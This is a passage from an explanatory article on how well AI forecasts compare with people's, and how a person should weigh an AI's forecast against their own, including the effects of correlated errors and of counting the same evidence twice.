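Ming reports the three kinds of user separately. Together, the 42 people with a model averaged a score of about 0.136, barely better than the people without one. By a rough calculation from the published figures, chance could easily produce that difference. The models alone had less than half the error of the people who used them.

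A few details make these numbers hard to trust. People who copied a model should have scored about as well as the model, but their error was nearly double the model's. The models may have answered at a different time or been given different wording, and Ming plans to fix the timing of forecasts in a larger study. She also excluded one participant with a Brier score of −0.005. Brier scores are averages of squared errors and can't be negative, so that score must have been recorded or processed incorrectly.

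Another 30 people in the pilot used a small model that replied with questions and gave no answers. Those who would have copied an answer scored 0.149, about the same as people with no AI. This is consistent with the idea that an assistant helps mainly by supplying a number, but the group was small and the model was the weakest of the four.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) cites another recent experiment by Kanis and others on business decisions. Using a language model changed how broadly and deeply people thought but didn't necessarily make their predictions more accurate, particularly when they were short of time.

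### How good is the model alone?

Language models have quickly become better at forecasting on their own. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, used questions from two quarters of a Metaculus tournament and found that leading models seemed to beat the human crowd but were significantly worse than a group of experts. A year later, the gap between models and experts had mostly closed on at least one test.

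The test is ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of forecasting questions on which AI systems compete with one another and with a superforecaster baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) that the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The *p*-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and 0.14 to 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Finding no significant difference doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good, but 0.41 is about what one would expect if they were.

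Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. AI systems had already matched superforecasters in May on questions generated from databases, where looking up past figures helps a lot.

These entries are more elaborate than ordinary chatbots. Cassi's system, for example, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. Someone who asks a general-purpose assistant for a probability may get a noticeably worse forecast.

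Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but several of its objections are good. The superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in July 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would do on today's questions, and it accepts that this estimate gets less reliable with time. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams that discuss new information as it arrives, and they forecast better that way.

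The lack of teamwork matters less for judging assistance than for testing whether AI can beat the best human forecasting, because the usual alternative to a person with an assistant is a single person without one. The age of the baseline is a bigger problem, and only new human forecasts can solve it. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to collect some in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy prediction markets. In an earlier analysis by the institute, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. If today's top systems do the same, their scores partly reflect the skill of the people betting in those markets. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US interest rates, in which an AI system that relied heavily on market data only matched the market. In September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while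 the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at times below 90%. The cut happened, but one correct forecast is weak evidence, and a 90% forecast would have had a Brier score only 0.01 worse than a 100% forecast.

Live contests avoid the problem of an old human baseline. The Hindustan Times reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. One man in Texas built the winning system, spending under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The questions covered about four months and included the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak.

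The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Good Judgment notes that Metaculus's own team of professionals had beaten the language models in all of its quarterly contests "by a large margin". But human forecasters already use AI for research, so some people in the cup probably had AI assistance and lost to a model working alone.

### Adding human judgment to a better forecast

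Csaszar and colleagues tested whether human judgment improves a strong model's forecasts. They used 30 technology projects raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. Language models and 346 managers recruited through Prolific read anonymous 500-word summaries of two projects at a time and picked the one that would raise more. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30. Everyone finished before the fundraising ended, and the researchers registered the predictions in advance.

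The researchers measured accuracy with a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and around 0 for a random one. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74. The best investor reached 0.45, the managers' combined ranking 0.19 and the worst investor 0.04. Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave 0.67, worse than Gemini's alone. Combining Gemini's with another strong model's gave 0.77, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

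The investor never saw Gemini's ranking. The researchers combined the two rankings afterwards with a formula. The tournament therefore shows the effect of mixing a weaker forecast into a stronger one, but not how people would use the model's advice. A person who saw Gemini's ranking might have changed only the few placings they had good reason to doubt. Csaszar and colleagues say their result doesn't rule out gains from that kind of collaboration.

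The comparison also covered only thirty projects, and the gap between Gemini and the best investor had a *p*-value of 0.063. Picking the best of about twenty models after seeing the results overstates how well that model forecasts. Gemini and the GPT-5 models were still among the strongest on a second set of 26 projects, though with somewhat lower scores.

The managers looked much better by another measure. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the five that raised the most, compared with 50% for the best investor's picks. But one project raised more than a third of all the money, so this measure depends heavily on identifying a few successful projects.

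People and algorithms did influence each other in an experiment by Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), described in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*. In April 2023, researchers from several fields traded contracts on whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. The market price served as the forecast. The results of the repeat studies weren't yet public. The algorithms that traded were not language models but simple programs trained on 402 earlier replications. Three fields had markets of all three kinds, with five findings each:

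| Field | Average error, algorithms alone | Average error, people alone | Average error, both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.452 | 0.414 | 0.411 |
| Sociology | 0.472 | 0.536 | 0.424 |
| Psychology | 0.528 | 0.378 | 0.523 |

Someone who always forecast 50% would have an average error of 0.5. Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that markets combining people and algorithms consistently matched or outperformed the other markets. In psychology, however, people did far better without the algorithms.

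The mixed market's advantage over the people-only market in sociology may come from a typing error. For one finding that replicated, the researchers list the people-only price as 0.23 but count it as a prediction that the finding would replicate, which would require a price above 0.5. If the price was 0.77, the people-only market's average error falls to 0.428, almost the same as the mixed market's.

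The algorithms put the chance of replication between 61% and 76% for all 30 findings in six fields, so their forecasts were little help in telling one finding from another. The researchers don't report randomly assigning people to the different markets, so the results can't show how well people use an algorithm's advice.

### How much should a person's own forecast count?

Simple arithmetic shows why adding a person can make a good forecast worse. Suppose a person's errors have a standard deviation of 2 and a model's have a standard deviation of 1, neither is biased, and their errors are unrelated. Their error variances are 4 and 1. If the person's forecast gets a weight of *h* and the model's gets 1 − *h*, the variance of the combined error is

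4*h*² + (1 − *h*)²

A plain average, with *h* at one half, gives 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, which is much better than the person's 4 but worse than the model's 1. The best weights are inversely proportional to each forecast's variance, which makes *h* one fifth and gives 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8. So even a person whose typical error is twice the model's can improve its forecasts, but only if the weight on the person is below two fifths.

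In the experiments described earlier, people moved roughly halfway towards the advice, in effect averaging it with their own forecast. In this example, that would make people far more accurate than they were alone but still less accurate than the model. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across many kinds of tasks.

A forecaster who is as accurate as the model should give its forecast half the weight. If both have an error variance of 1 and their errors are uncorrelated, the simple average has an error variance of 0.5. So if the best AI systems are as accurate as superforecasters, the average of a superforecaster's forecast and such a system's should be more accurate than either alone. Most people should give the system much more than half the weight.

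The case for including the person weakens if the two tend to make the same mistakes. With standard deviations of 2 and 1 as before:

| Correlation between errors | Variance of a plain average | Best weight on the person | Variance at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.125 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.00 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the person has nothing to add.

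Something close to this seems to have happened in the venture tournament. If Csaszar and colleagues weighted the investor's and Gemini's rankings equally, the combined figure of 0.67 implies that the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.58, so the investor was right about many of the same projects as Gemini. The best weight on the investor would then have been about 4%, and it would have raised Gemini's accuracy of 0.74 by less than 0.001.

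In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, the accuracy of the best statistical model and that of the best human-only pool had a correlation of only 0.3 across questions, so they often did badly on different ones. Language models may share more of people's errors than statistical models do, and so improve people's forecasts less.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found a correlation of 0.963 between people's errors and GPT-5's on ForecastBench questions. This figure is probably too high because both errors are calculated from the same outcome, as with the similar figure in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. The human forecasts also have an average squared error of 0.514, about twice what someone would get by answering 50% every time, and it isn't clear why. Byun and Wilder adjusted the human forecasts to fit the outcomes as well as possible, which reduced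 the error to 0.154. Adding GPT-5's forecasts by a cautious formula didn't reduce it further.

Telling GPT-5 to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlation to about 0.5, but the combined error improved only to 0.153. The correlation was lower still, at 0.22, when people and GPT-5 predicted the results of 43 social science experiments from 2016 to 2022, and combining their predictions reduced error by about 3%. GPT-5 may have seen some of those results in training.

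Choosing the best weight for each forecast requires knowing how accurate each forecaster is and how much their errors overlap. People rarely know this about an assistant, especially when companies keep replacing the underlying model. Byun and Wilder prove that a person who is unsure of the model's accuracy can still be sure of improving on their own forecast if the two make opposite errors. If the errors overlap, this holds only when the person's forecasts are poor enough, or the model's good enough, to outweigh the overlap.

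### Counting the same evidence twice

A person can also go wrong by treating the model's agreement as new evidence. Suppose someone thinks an event has a 50% chance, then reads a news report that raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. Their assistant's forecast, based on the same report, is also 80%. It adds no information, so the person should stay at 80%. If they count it as independent support, they multiply the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, and forecast 94%. When the true chance is 80%, this raises their expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.18, which is worse than the person or the model would have scored alone.

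MIT researchers call this correlation neglect, and WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (2026) describes their mathematical model of it. In their model, when people ignore a large overlap between what they know and what the AI knows, the pair performs worse than either alone. A more capable AI makes this worse, because people take its agreement as stronger confirmation. Some distrust helps, as in the news example, where a person who let the assistant's answer only double the odds would say 89%, and the added error would fall by more than half.

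The press release describes a theory of how people might behave but no experiment, so it can't show whether forecasters double-count evidence, or how often. Double-counting would produce the overconfidence that Sun and colleagues measured in quizzes, but so would trusting the model too much, and they didn't test whether double-counting was the cause.

To tell these mistakes apart, experimenters could give people and their assistant either the same documents or different ones, and tell only some people whether the documents match. People who weigh advice well should become more confident when an assistant with different documents agrees with them, and hardly change when it has read the same ones. Prediction markets could easily cause this problem in real forecasting. Someone who sees 80% on a market, then hears 80% from an assistant that consulted the same market, has heard only one opinion,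 even if the assistant supplies a page of reasons.
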